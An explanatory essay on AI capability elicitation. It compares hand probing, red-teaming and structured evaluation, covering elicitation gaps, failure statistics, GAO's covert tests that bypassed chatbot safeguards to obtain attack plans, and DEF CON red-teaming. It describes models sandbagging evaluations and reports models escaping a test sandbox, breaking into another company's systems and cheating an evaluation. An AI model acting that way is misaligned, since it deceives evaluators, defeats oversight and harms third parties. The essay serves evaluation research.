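# How much informal hands-on probing reveals about an AI model, compared with systematic capability elicitation

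## What are the three ways of finding out what a model can do?

Capability elicitation is deliberate work to get a trained AI model's best performance on a task. The models here are large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers train them on an enormous amount of text and then have to test them to find out what they can do. Most people test a model by opening a chat window, asking for something hard and looking at the answer. Companies and governments also hire specialists to attack the model, and run experiments that tune everything around it to get its highest score. These approaches can lead to very different conclusions about the same model. The elicitation gap is the difference between the performance seen in a given test and the performance seen after a better effort with the same model. It matters most for dangerous abilities, such as helping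 with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, because a developer who misses one may release the model without the safeguards it needs.

### What happens between training and use

A developer first trains a neural network to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a vast amount of text. This produces a base model, a very large set of numbers (the weights) that turns any text into a plausible continuation. A base model holds a great deal of knowledge but is awkward to use. If someone types in a question, it may respond with four more questions, as though continuing an exam paper.

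The developer therefore fine-tunes it, which means training it further on chosen examples and on rewards for good answers. Fine-tuning teaches the model to follow instructions, work through a problem at length and write properly formed commands to other software. The developer also trains the model to refuse certain requests, even when it could carry them out. Some developers keep a second version without refusals, called a helpful-only model, for testing.

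After that the weights normally stay fixed, but much of the setup around them can still change. The system prompt gives the model instructions and background before the user types anything. Tools let the model do more than write to the user. The model writes a command in an agreed format, ordinary software carries it out (for example, by running a program or searching the web), and the result is added to the text the model reads next. A scaffold is the software that runs this exchange in a loop, handles errors, and stores notes when the work involves more text than the model can take in at once. The token budget limits how much the model can read and write in one attempt, so a bigger budget allows longer reasoning and more checking.

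Every test therefore measures a model's weights together with a prompt, a budget, and any tools or scaffold. The EU AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025), which AI companies can sign to show that they comply with European law, allows for this by treating one model as potentially many versions, with different fine-tuning, tools and safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists several ways to get more out of a model than a simple query does, including prompts that encourage planning, access to a command line, and picking the best of several answers.

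### The three methods

Informal probing is trying a model by hand, usually in a chat window, with no fixed tasks, scoring or comparison group. Anybody can do it, and a session lasts minutes or hours. The tester uses the public product, with the developer's system prompt and refusals in place. The result is an impression, perhaps with a screenshot. Informal probing costs almost nothing and can turn up behaviour that no test designer thought to look for. But a failure is hard to interpret, because the tester learns only that one person's wording did not work that day.

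In expert red-teaming, specialists in a dangerous field or in attacking AI systems try to get a model to give harmful help or behave harmfully. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes two forms. Scenario-based probing follows steps the testers set in advance, such as those of a particular crime. Goal-based probing starts from a broad aim (the institute's example is "make a lot of money") and explores how far the model can get. Testers may have access to anything from the public product to a version without safeguards. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's draft guideline *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) recommends a clearly defined task, a measure of success, and at least as much information about the model as an attacker would have.

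Red-teaming produces a demonstration and an expert's judgement of how much it matters. According to the AI Security Institute, a full exercise can take several weeks, and the testers usually try each scenario only once. A single attempt can prove that something is possible if it succeeds, but a failure is much weaker evidence that it is impossible.

Structured elicitation is elicitation run as an experiment, with a baseline, fixed tasks, scoring, and separate tasks for development and testing. Beth Barnes of METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities, explained the idea in the podcast interview *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes* (AXRP, 2024). Barnes said METR has in mind a protocol, whereas a benchmark is usually just a dataset. Under this protocol, the tester fixes avoidable failures on the development tasks, then runs the test tasks and checks for signs that the measurement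 has gone wrong. The tasks are kept separate because a team that tunes its prompts on the same tasks it later scores will overestimate the model's abilities.

The result this time is a number, with a description of the set-up that produced it. METR hoped that a small, experienced team could complete its version of the procedure within a month, and the AI Office considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluation methods. Evaluators need at least programmatic access to the model, and would also like the helpful-only version and permission to fine-tune.

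Automating a test does not make it structured elicitation. A team can run a thousand questions through a model with the default prompt, grade the answers by machine, and still miss most of what better prompts and tools would have brought out. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the US standards agency NIST recommends automated benchmarks particularly where time, expertise or resources are short, but acknowledges that they cannot meet every aim. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, includes elicitation experiments as part of carrying out an automated evaluation.

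The order in which testers use the methods matters too. The AI Security Institute has piloted a tiered system that starts with automated tests, which take a few days. Concerning or surprising results lead to one to two weeks of partly manual work, then full red-teaming if needed. The institute has low confidence that the automated tests show the most advanced capabilities possible, and it calls how far their results can substitute for those of the slower tiers an open question. If the automated tests miss an ability, testers won't go on to the slower work that would have found it.

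Uplift studies compare people who have a model with people who have only ordinary resources such as the internet. They measure what people achieve with the model, which may be well below what the model can do. The UK's AI Safety Institute (2024), as it was then called, listed uplift studies alongside red-teaming from the start.

### One planted bug, three testers

In an invented example, a town library calculates its late fees with a program of twelve files. Somebody has planted a bug that makes the program charge one day too many for any loan that runs across 29 February. We want to know whether a particular model can find the bug.

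A library volunteer asks a model to find a bug that is in the calendar file, but pastes in only the file that calculates fees. The model suggests three sensible changes, then a fourth when asked again, and none of them fixes the bug. After twenty minutes, the volunteer concludes that the model is bad at finding subtle errors.

A programmer with long experience of date-handling code spends two days on the same question. The programmer supplies all twelve files, asks for a list of every assumption the code makes about the calendar, and then asks the model to work through a loan from 20 February to 5 March, day by day. On the third try the model points to the faulty line. The programmer concludes that the model can find the bug with guidance, but it is hard to say how much guidance, since choosing a loan in late February was most of the solution.

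A research team builds 100 small programs, each with a planted bug, and keeps 60 for the final test. With one plain prompt, no tools and a single attempt, the model finds 9 of the 60 bugs, or 15%. The team then works on the other 40 programs and reads the transcripts. In some runs, the team's own software has cut off the last file. In others, the model stops at the first suspicious line with most of its budget unused. In a few, it refuses because a request to find flaws in code resembles a request for help with hacking. The team fixes these problems, lets the model run the programs on sample inputs, and raises the budget. When the team retests the model on the 60 programs, it finds 39 of the bugs, or 65%.

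The team can report that this model, with this scaffold and this budget, finds about two thirds of bugs of this kind. It cannot tell from the figure whether the volunteer would have reached the same result, or whether a better scaffold would reach 80%. The 65% might also be too high. If the team had taken its programs from a public website, for example, the answers could have been in the model's training data.

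### Cannot, will not, or not given the means

A model that fails a test gets a zero whether it lacks the ability, refuses to do the task, or fails because the tester didn't provide the files, tools or budget it needed.

METR (2024) built its elicitation guidelines around a similar distinction between "real" failures, which have no obvious fix, and "spurious" ones, which have an easy fix that works on nearly any task. Reasoning wrongly about a difficult technical concept is a real failure. Spurious failures include ethical refusals, a false statement that the model cannot use the internet, a bug that truncates the instructions, and a token limit that stops the run too soon. The evaluator should correct spurious failures even during the final test, by rerunning the task, patching the run or counting it as a success. The evaluator tries to train or engineer away real failures on the development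 tasks, but does not correct any that remain in the test. METR also has a class of "tradeoffs", where fixing the failure on one task may hurt performance on another. For example, a model may check every step so carefully that it runs out of budget.

METR offered these categories as "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses" and had not yet run a full evaluation with them. Sorting failures into them takes judgement, and an evaluator who dismisses a real failure as spurious will overestimate the model.

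The wording of a reply does not always show whether a model can't do a task or won't. In *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026), the researchers needed to separate replies that cited a missing tool from replies that declined because the request was harmful. One reply can do both, and in plain conversation the researchers could not reliably identify refusals from the form of the text, so they used a second language model as a judge, alongside pattern-matching software. Statements of inability can also be false, and *When Tools Get in the Way* (2026) examines some that demonstrably are. The same paper cites earlier work on sandbagging, in which a capable model deliberately gives bad answers without any sign of refusal. In that work, researchers had instructed or fine-tuned the models to underperform.

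A model can also be willing to help with a task without being very good at it. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (Lukošiūtė and Swanda, 2025) tested the leading models at the time as cybersecurity assistants and found high rates of compliance but only moderate accuracy. Counting refusals without grading the answers would have made the models look more dangerous.

A dangerous-capability test has to identify why a model failed, because some causes of failure protect people much more reliably than others. A real lack of ability protects everyone until there is a better model or technique. A missing tool protects people until somebody connects one, which may take an afternoon. A refusal protects them only as long as the safeguard holds. METR expects small amounts of fine-tuning to remove ethical refusals, and anyone with a copy of the weights, published or stolen, can fine-tune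 the model. In the AI Safety Institute's early tests of 2023 models, users bypassed the safeguards, in some cases immediately.

A developer who mistakes refusal for inability will therefore conclude that the model needs little protection, without recognizing that its refusals are already providing it. This is why the AI Security Institute asks companies for the helpful-only version as well as the one they plan to release. Companies that sign the AI Office's code commit to giving evaluators, where appropriate, the version with the fewest safety measures. They must also pay for enough engineering to find the bugs and refusals that artificially lower a score.

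### Whose effort should the test match?

How hard a tester should try to draw out a capability depends on which users the test is meant to represent. The AI Security Institute notes that malicious users differ in their skill at elicitation, in the subject knowledge they need to write good prompts and judge the answers, and in computing power. A novice using a chat window asks plain questions and may not recognise a wrong answer. A skilled criminal can write a scaffold, pay for many attempts and spot a useful fragment in a bad reply. A state team can also fine-tune the model on data that nobody else has. The U.S. AI Safety Institute accordingly treats a criminal organisation and a nation state as separate threat profiles, even when both would use the same capability.

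Whether a model makes a harm feasible depends as much on what the actor already has as on what the model adds. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a ladder leading up to a gate, the point at which a particular harm becomes feasible. Each actor already has some rungs, such as money, laboratories or expertise, and the model supplies others. The same help from a model may be enough for a well-equipped laboratory to cause the harm, while a novice remains far from able to.

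To imitate novices, the AI Security Institute suggests taking prompts directly from recorded conversations between inexperienced users and AI systems. For stronger opponents, the AI Office's code commits companies to at least match the elicitation abilities of the relevant misusers. In its provisions on model theft, the code describes a serious non-state attacker as roughly ten experienced cybersecurity professionals with several months and up to €1 million. An evaluation of 20 business days by a small team falls well short of that. When such a gap remains, the U.S. AI Safety Institute advises compensating by making the red team's job easier, for instance by granting extra access or splitting a complex task into parts.

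A mismatch can also exaggerate the danger, since expert elicitation overstates what a novice would get out of the model today. But once somebody publishes a good scaffold, a novice can download it and get more out of the same model. The AI Security Institute counts the release of new agent frameworks among the reasons to test a model again.

Sometimes the actor to match is the model itself. According to CSIS, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that models in an internal cybersecurity evaluation had escaped their isolated test environment. They reached the internet, which the testers had withheld, and broke into systems at another AI company, Hugging Face, where they obtained information that helped them cheat on the evaluation.

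## How can anyone measure what a test missed?

A published elicitation gap is the difference between a model's score on one test and its higher score on a better test. Nobody ever observes the model's ceiling, which is the best it could do with any prompt, tools, budget or further training. If the higher score is genuine, the first score falls short of the ceiling by at least the published gap.

### One success outweighs many failures

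Solving a task in a fair test shows that a model can do it, but a failure may have causes other than inability. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) conclude in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that tests can set a lower bound on what a model can do but never an upper bound, because there is no principled way to check that the elicitation was as good as possible.

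One example of a test that understated a model's ability is CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark that includes exploiting buffer overflows, a common kind of memory error. In the original test, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of them. A later effort called Project Naptime gave the same model a new scaffold, and it exploited 71% in a single attempt, about 14 times the original rate, and 100% with several attempts.

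A success is also limited evidence, because it doesn't show how often the model would succeed or whether it would manage a real task that differs from the test. A failure is even weaker evidence when the report leaves out how the testers asked the model to do the task. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers on AI capabilities, calls a capability claim without its elicitation conditions "just a claim about a testing configuration".

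The underestimate can also grow as models improve. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) shows this with a theoretical model in which evaluators estimate ability from the dangers they detect. In one scenario, the detection rate drops to 0.1 above a certain level of ability, perhaps because nobody had the resources to build harder tests. Once the AI system passes that level, the estimate falls further and further behind its real ability.

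### What a run of failures shows

Suppose each attempt at a task succeeds with probability p. The chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^n. At p = 1%, that chance is 9.6% for ten attempts and 99.3% for 500. A tester who tries ten times will probably report that the model can't do the task, even though an attacker who can make 500 attempts and recognise a success will almost certainly get one.

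The same formula shows how much a run of failures rules out. To find a 95% upper bound on p after n straight failures, we solve (1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives the value of p at which such a run would happen only 5% of the time. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p, so the bound is roughly 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 straight failures, the bound is 1%. After only ten, the approximation is rough, and the exact bound is 26%.

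Ruling out rare successes therefore takes many attempts. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that a tester needs 299 trials without a success to keep the risk of wrongly clearing a model below 5% when the true success rate is 1%, and almost 30,000 when it is 0.01%. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, applied similar statistics to published data and found that several widely cited negative results came from too few trials to support the policy claims made alongside them.

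The arithmetic applies to bad behaviour as well as to ability. In *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026), the most capable agent tested did irreversible damage on one task out of 20, and only in some runs. A single run showed no damage 84% of the time, so a tester would need 18 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

All of this assumes that the attempts are independent and that the method of asking stays the same. Even if the library volunteer's two requests in the earlier example counted as independent attempts, the upper bound on p would be 78%, and it would apply only to requests that leave out the calendar file. A thousand more failures on such requests would lower the bound to 0.3%, but they wouldn't show what the model could do when given the file.

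Independence often fails in less obvious ways. Kaur counts a hundred probes from one expert as a single trial if the expert adjusts each probe in light of the last reply. A second trial requires a different expert, starting afresh with no shared notes. Long lists of prompts have a milder version of the problem, since their writers tend to produce many variants of a few templates. If 500 prompts come in families of 25, with a correlation of 0.1 between results in the same family, they provide about as much information as 147 independent prompts. The upper bound after a clean run then rises from 0.6% to roughly 2%.

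Kaur still sees value in clean results. A model with a 1% rate of harmful answers should produce about five in 520 prompts, so seeing none is good evidence that the rate is lower. A skilled red-team campaign can provide much more evidence per trial. Suppose a red team's method succeeds against 90% of models that have a dangerous trait and 10% of models that don't. One failed campaign then cuts the odds that the model has the trait by a factor of nine. In Kaur's example of a fixed prompt list that rarely triggers the harm, it takes about 4,400 prompts without a harmful answer to cut the odds that much. But if the red team's method succeeds against 85% of models without the trait, instead of 10%, one failure cuts the odds by only a third.

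To measure the first of those rates, a tester has to try the method on a model known to have the ability. Kaur says that laboratories routinely build such models, but almost none report how often their tests detect the ability in them. Reporting this seems to me the easiest improvement to make, because a laboratory that found nothing could then say how likely its test was to find the ability if the model had it.

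### When can a test set an upper limit?

A developer may not need to know everything a model could do. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* distinguishes two narrower limits. The first is the most that human users could get a model to do through prompting, scaffolding or fine-tuning. The second is the most the model might do because inputs in real use unlock behaviour that the tests did not.

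A developer can use a red team to estimate an upper limit on what human users could get a model to do. The limit holds if the team has more skill and labour than the people it represents, and if the model and everything around it stay fixed. Redwood gives the example of a team of 100 full-time contractors, who would outnumber the likely pool of lone terrorists and probably be more skilled. The team would not outmatch the whole open-source community, but it can adopt any better scaffold that community publishes and run the tests again. If the model is still on the developer's secure servers, the developer can respond to the new results.

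Barnett and Thiergart accept this argument in principle, although they think tests cannot establish a ceiling. They think it extremely likely that current evaluations overlook important threats or fail to draw out what the model can do. They also doubt that evaluators can match a nation state. Part of the evaluators' advantage comes from having the helpful-only model and permission to fine-tune, and that part disappears if someone steals the weights.

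Testing by a skilled red team doesn't establish what a model could do with new inputs, because the model may be deliberately performing badly. A model that sandbags in this way might stop once something in its work suggests that the test is over. Redwood describes two ways a developer could argue that this hasn't happened.

One approach is to prompt a helpful-only model and argue that nothing is making it underperform. The developer lists the possible causes of underperformance, such as a lingering aversion to harmful tasks or a habit of imitating what a human would do. Helpful-only training should remove causes that affect many tasks, as a general aversion to harm probably does. It might not remove sandbagging that the model reserves for a few strategically important tests. For that, the developer needs separate evidence, for example that the model cannot work out such a strategy, or that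 its scores follow the trend set by earlier models without unexplained gaps. Redwood judged that models at the time were barely at the threshold of this kind of deceptive reasoning, but someone has to reassess this for each new model.

The alternative is to fine-tune the model on the dangerous task itself. This works only if a model that would underperform on the test tasks also does so on the training tasks, if the training penalises it for that, and if the penalty actually changes its behaviour. Each condition can fail:

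- A developer with ten dangerous tasks might use five for training and five for testing. If the model sandbags only when asked to collude with another AI system, and that task falls in the test half, training never touches the problem.
- Human graders can't reward good work that they don't recognise as good.
- In reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards for its own attempts, it can avoid ever trying the strategy that would reveal the ability.

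*What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) uses a formal model to argue that a capable system can behave exactly like one that lacks the ability, so a safety argument based only on behaviour has to assume that the system is cooperating. Pushing such a system harder does not help, although an evaluator able to draw finer distinctions might. Redwood is more hopeful about training, but calls its effectiveness "a messy empirical question".

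### Four measures of a gap

The simplest measure subtracts one score from the other and gives the gap in percentage points, as METR did in its 2024 experiment with GPT-4. A second measure divides the higher score by the lower, which can give a quite different impression. Rises from 5% to 30% and from 60% to 85% are both 25 points, but the first multiplies the score by 6 and the second by only 1.4. Comparing failure rates instead makes the second rise look larger. It cuts failures from 40% to 15%, a factor of 2.7, while the first cuts them from 95% to 70%, a factor of 1.4.

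Neither measure handles very low scores well. A rise from 0% to 1% is only one percentage point, and its ratio is undefined because it divides by zero. Yet with that rise, an attacker who can make 500 independent attempts and check the results goes from never succeeding to almost always succeeding.

A third measure is the ratio of time horizons. A time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. If a model completes half of the 30-minute tasks with a plain prompt and half of the two-hour tasks with a better scaffold, the ratio is 4. A test of only five-minute tasks might show no gap between these set-ups, since both would score close to 100%. Horizons can also change with the token budget, so a fair comparison requires stating the budget for each set-up.

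The fourth measure is compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training computation would have to increase to produce the same improvement. If a better prompt helps a model as much as five times the training computation would have, the gain is 5. This puts maths and coding scores on one scale and lets us compare an afternoon's work on a scaffold with the cost of a new model.

### How Davidson and colleagues estimated the gains

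Most published compute-equivalent gains for elicitation techniques go back to Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They relied entirely on other researchers' results, looking for cases where a small model with some enhancement beat a larger model without it. They then divided the larger model's training computation by the smaller one's to get a minimum gain. For example, Toolformer, a small model fine-tuned to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine, beat GPT-3 on several benchmarks. GPT-3 had used about 20 times as much training computation, so the gain was at least 20.

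Where no such pair existed, they estimated the gain from the trend. In one case, better training of the model that checks maths answers raised the score by 8 points. A model with about 200 times more training computation had scored 20 points higher than the small one. If scores rise linearly with the logarithm of computation, 8 points correspond to 200^(8/20), or about 8 times more computation.

They sorted the enhancements into five kinds, and the table gives one example of each. The figures are historical and come from models such as GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM.

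| Kind | Example | Compute-equivalent gain | Fine-tuning cost, as a share of training | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Toolformer | Over 20 on facts, maths and dates; none on translation | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Prompting | Chain of thought (asking for step-by-step reasoning) | Over 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10 times |
| Scaffolding | LATS, an agent that explores and compares several lines of attack | Over 10 on a coding benchmark | None | About 80 times |
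| Choosing among solutions | A second model picks the best of 100 answers | Over 26 on a maths benchmark | About 0.05% | 200 times |
| Better data | Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific text | About 5 on science benchmarks; over 67 on hard maths | About 10% | Unchanged |

Most of the techniques Davidson and colleagues studied had a gain above 5, and fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training. A developer who skipped these techniques could have underestimated a model's capabilities by as much as a generation of training would add. The researchers therefore recommended testing with the best enhancements available and leaving a safety margin for future ones.

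The individual numbers are much less reliable than that general finding. PaLM's largest version was trained on too little text for its size, so the extra computation improved it less than it should have, which made prompting look better by comparison. When Davidson and colleagues re-estimated chain of thought with other models, they got gains of only 1.2 to 2 on seven of eight datasets. On the eighth, the larger model did worse than the smaller one, so the estimate was meaningless.

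The measure is also unreliable when more training barely improves performance. For cleaned data combined with a majority vote among many answers, the trend method gave a gain of 6 on one maths benchmark and 1,200,000 on another. Davidson and colleagues called some of these estimates implausibly high. They couldn't calculate a gain at all for many scaffolds, because no amount of training would let a bare language model do some of the same tasks, such as operating laboratory equipment.

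Compute-equivalent gain has become harder to interpret since 2023. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, the initial training on text used to take 90–99% of training computation and tracked ability fairly well. Developers now put much more computation into later stages, including training models to reason. A model that already reasons step by step has no obvious baseline for measuring the gain from a chain-of-thought prompt. Eli and Joel tried to project the gains forward in *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, a follow-up for the risk-assessment group SaferAI, but concluded that the data were insufficient. They wanted experiments on how the enhancements combine, and experiments using benchmarks closer to dangerous capabilities.

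### What makes a gap look too large

A weak baseline can easily produce a large gap. In the library example, part of the rise from 15% to 65% came from the research team fixing its own software. If somebody had published the 15% as a finding about the model, the 50-point gap would be a fair measure of what that test missed, but it overstates what better elicitation adds to a competent test. Davidson and colleagues faced the same problem when they measured a technique in which a model wrote its own coding puzzles and trained on the solutions. The gain was over 22 against a model with no fine-tuning for coding, and they expected it to be smaller against a stronger baseline. The AI Security Institute advises evaluators to report what elicitation they did for each evaluation, which at least lets readers judge the baseline.

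Tuning prompts on the test tasks creates an apparent improvement through luck. Suppose a team tries ten prompts on the same 60 tasks, and the model has a 50% chance of solving each task whichever prompt it gets. Chance will typically move each score about 6 points up or down, and the best of the ten will average around 60%. The team would then report a ten-point improvement from a prompt that made no difference. On fresh tasks, the same prompt would score about 50%.

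Keeping only the best of ten runs with a single prompt has the same effect. Counting a task as solved when any of ten attempts succeeds is different, provided this rule is disclosed, because a real user who can recognise a correct answer could do the same. Researchers can also introduce selection when they gather results from other papers. Davidson and colleagues generally kept the highest gain they found on each benchmark, and suspected that researchers were more likely to publish a comparison with larger models when it made their technique look good.

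Tasks that the model saw in training can shrink or widen a gap. If the model has memorised the answers, it may score well even with a plain prompt, leaving little room for improvement. But a longer budget may give it more chances to recall a published solution, and a search tool may let it find one. This raises the score and widens the gap, although the model is no better at solving problems that have no published solution.

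## What do non-specialists find when they probe a model by hand?

People with no special expertise in attacking AI systems can get harmful help from widely used chatbots. Some of the best evidence comes from *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which carries out investigations for Congress. In spring 2026, GAO staff posed as would-be attackers and obtained a plan for a terrorist attack from each of the four most used chatbots. GAO withheld the prompts and the details that would make the plans usable.

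### Four covert tests

Senator Maggie Hassan had asked GAO how people could misuse commercial AI. GAO used usage statistics to choose Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok. After talking to experts, it settled on two scenarios: building a bomb to cause mass casualties and attacking the electrical grid to cause economic harm. GAO assigned two chatbots to each scenario at random and tested each chatbot once. The companies didn't know about the tests, and GAO has not revealed which chatbot produced which plan.

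Each chatbot produced an attack plan in less than 12 hours, with a method and a specific target in a major US city. Three of the four also suggested when to attack. The prompts triggered safeguards on every platform, including refusals, removed information and suspended accounts. The investigators bypassed these safeguards with common techniques.

One company later reviewed more than 300 of the prompts with GAO. According to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026), the company classed about a third of the replies as benign answers, a third as refusals and a third as redirections towards something less harmful. Those proportions leave almost no room for harmful replies, yet the investigators still obtained a plan. Either GAO and the company disagreed about which replies were harmful, or the rounded figures leave out a few harmful replies that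 mattered a great deal. In both cases, the refusal rate is a poor measure of whether the safeguards worked.

GAO then checked whether the plans were viable. It asked experts which parts it could safely verify, then checked those parts through research, surveillance and interviews. It consulted a bomb squad commander at a large city's fire department, among others, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026). Kevin Walsh, who directs GAO's audits of IT and cybersecurity, said the experts had confirmed that the explosives would detonate and that the grid attack would have an effect.

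GAO used "viable" for plans that a person could probably carry out, according to *Washington just caught 4 AI chatbots planning terror attacks* (Lichtenberg, 2026). GAO did not test every step, and it found some errors, including a map with roads in the wrong places.

The companies did not deny the central finding. Anthropic, which makes Claude, accepted that "a determined tester can get harmful content" from its system. It said it uses several layers of safeguards because it assumes any one of them can fail. OpenAI said GAO had tested an older version of ChatGPT, and Google also said the tests used earlier models. All four companies, including Grok's developer SpaceXAI, said they had improved their models and safeguards since the spring, but checking this would require another test.

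### What four successes can prove

GAO's result is strong evidence that a persistent user could get harmful help from these products in spring 2026. One success per chatbot is enough to show this, and GAO succeeded with every chatbot it tested. Walsh said the tests were not "a statistically significant sample", which matters for estimating how often such attempts succeed.

Suppose a whole session with one chatbot, lasting up to 12 hours, produces a viable plan with probability p. One success in one attempt rules out rates below about 5% at the usual 95% confidence level, but not a rate of 10%. Pooling the four tests raises the bound to about 47%, because four successes in a row have probability p⁴, which equals 0.05 when p is about 0.47. A typical success rate of roughly half or more would therefore fit the results, but only if the chatbots were equally vulnerable and the sessions were independent.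 The sessions may not have been independent, since investigators could have applied what they learned from one chatbot to the next.

The tests also can't be used to rank the chatbots, because GAO tested each one only once. Random assignment stopped GAO from deliberately giving a particular company the easier scenario, but a difference between two plans could still come from the chatbot, the scenario, the investigator or luck. FedScoop reports that Anthropic objected to the comparison between models, which is a reasonable objection given this design.

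It is harder to say which users the investigators represent, but the tests are better evidence about a determined amateur than about a typical user. The investigators used common techniques, so they didn't need the skills of a professional attacker of AI systems. But they were persistent, and GAO acknowledges that the time needed could vary with the topic and the user's experience. They also had experts to check the plans afterwards. Someone working alone might not notice that the roads on a map were wrong, or might give up after the first suspended account.

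GAO's results do not show the most these models could do, because an investigator who wants one workable plan can stop after getting it. GAO mainly found that the models' refusals did not hold. It did not try to measure how much a plan could have improved with better tools or more computation.

### How much did the chatbots add?

A viable plan from a chatbot is most worrying if the same person couldn't have produced one without it. According to the summary of GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, the information "wasn't new", but the chatbots assembled it into plans within hours instead of weeks or months. The summary gives no measurement to support the figure of weeks or months. The results table covers four chatbots but not a person working with only a search engine.

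A hypothetical experiment shows why that comparison matters. Twenty people get 12 hours each to write a plan, ten with a chatbot and ten with only a search engine, and experts judge the plans without knowing which group wrote them. If nine chatbot users and eight search users succeed, the chatbot made little difference to who could write a viable plan, although it might have saved time. If only one search user succeeds compared with nine chatbot users, it made a large difference. GAO's four successes out of four are compatible with either outcome. Uplift studies of novices make this kind of comparison.

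GAO's claim about speed is still plausible. Collecting scattered information and fitting it to a particular place and date is tedious, and language models are good at it. Saving a would-be attacker several weeks could matter even if that attacker would eventually have finished without help, because some people would give up before finishing. A comparison group would help to measure how many.

Having a plan is also very different from carrying it out. ABC News notes that, according to the authorities, gunmen in Florida and Canada used AI to plan mass shootings. It also mentions an AI company's disclosure that users in Yemen tried and failed to build missiles with its model. These cases show that people with violent aims are already asking AI for help, though the gunmen may not have needed it and the people building missiles may still have found it useful.

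In *What Did We Actually Measure?* (2026), the biochemist Steph Batalis argues that people should read AI safety evaluations the way scientists read experiments, by asking what a test measured and which claims the measurement supports. In one of Batalis's examples, a researcher finds less of a certain protein in cells after a treatment and concludes that the treatment suppresses its production. The measurement is correct, but the cells might be making just as much of the protein as before and breaking it down faster, so the researcher needs another experiment to support the conclusion.

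The same problem arises when a test stands in for the ability people care about. A multiple-choice question about the capital of Laos is much easier than the same question with no options, because recognising an answer takes less knowledge than recalling it. Batalis also points out that a model may be able to find errors researchers planted in a laboratory protocol but be unable to help someone whose experiment has failed.

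Batalis's first question has a fairly clear answer for GAO's work. GAO measured whether its investigators could obtain plans that experts considered workable. The result supports the claim that the safeguards on four products failed against common techniques, but it does not establish how much more likely an attack has become. That depends on what people could already do, how many would try, and how many could carry out the plan. No single experiment has to answer every question, so Batalis's point is not a criticism of evaluations. A government could use GAO's result as it stands to decide whether companies can rely on refusals alone, but it would need much more to estimate the number of additional attacks.

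### What happens when thousands of people try?

In August 2023, the organisers of the DEF CON 31 hacker convention in Las Vegas let the public attack eight language models from leading companies. Over two and a half days, 2,244 people held more than 17,000 conversations in 50-minute sessions, covering 21 topics including cybersecurity, misinformation and human rights. Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit that helped run the event, published the results in *Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge* (2024).

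The participants got models to state false facts, make mathematical errors and reveal information they were supposed to keep hidden. Bloomberg reported that one student persuaded a chatbot to agree that 9 + 10 = 21. Humane Intelligence found that the most successful strategies were hard to distinguish from ordinary prompt-writing. This makes it harder for developers to spot attackers by their wording, and means that innocent users can run into the same failures.

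Mass testing has a statistical advantage over a few long sessions because different people try different ideas. Eight models and 21 topics make 168 combinations, so 17,000 conversations spread evenly would give about 100 for each. If all 100 had failed on some combination, the rule of three would put the success rate below about 3% for similar participants in similar conversations. The DEF CON participants weren't completely independent, though, since people at a convention talk to each other and a competition rewards copying what works.

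The exercise could not show what the models would do with a week of work, a good scaffold or a specialist in charge. A participant with 50 minutes and a choice of challenges has little reason to spend the whole session on a difficult one. The models are long out of date, so the results are now mainly useful as a record of what a crowd can and can't find.

Volunteers trying to break a model also tell us little about normal use. NIST tried to cover both attacks and normal use in the pilot of its Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme, launched in 2024. It tested the same AI applications in three ways: model testing, in which evaluators sent the application prepared prompts; red-teaming, in which people tried to make it break its rules; and field testing, in which people used it for its ordinary purpose.

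NIST chose harmless tasks for the pilot. One application had to discuss television series without giving away the plot, one planned meals for people with particular dietary needs, and one gave travel advice. The television task stands in for a more serious problem, which is how to discuss a subject helpfully while withholding some information about it. Testers can try to extract a plot twist without endangering anyone, and almost anybody can recognise a success. But protecting a plot twist may be easier or harder than protecting dangerous technical knowledge, and we can't tell which from the pilot.

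NIST also combined trained reviewers' judgements of the conversations with questionnaires from the participants. Comparing the two can show when a user was satisfied with an answer that a reviewer marked as wrong. Informal probing normally provides only the user's judgement.

The three kinds of test measure different things about one application. If it never reveals a plot to ordinary users but does so in a third of red-team sessions, its safeguards work against careless questions but are too weak for determined ones. A developer who ran only the field test would miss that weakness. GAO's design can't show how an application behaves in ordinary use, because its investigators were always trying to cause trouble.

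### What a short chat leaves out

Even a large number of short conversations can miss whole categories of ability, most obviously the ability to do long tasks that require tools. Someone who asks a chatbot how it would investigate a fault in a large program will get a description of the work. To find out whether the model can do the work, the tester has to give it the program, let it run commands, and leave it alone for perhaps several hours. Some consumer chatbots can now run code and search the web, which makes such tasks easier to test in a chat window than before. But a person watching tends to interrupt, and a subscription may limit how long the model can continue.

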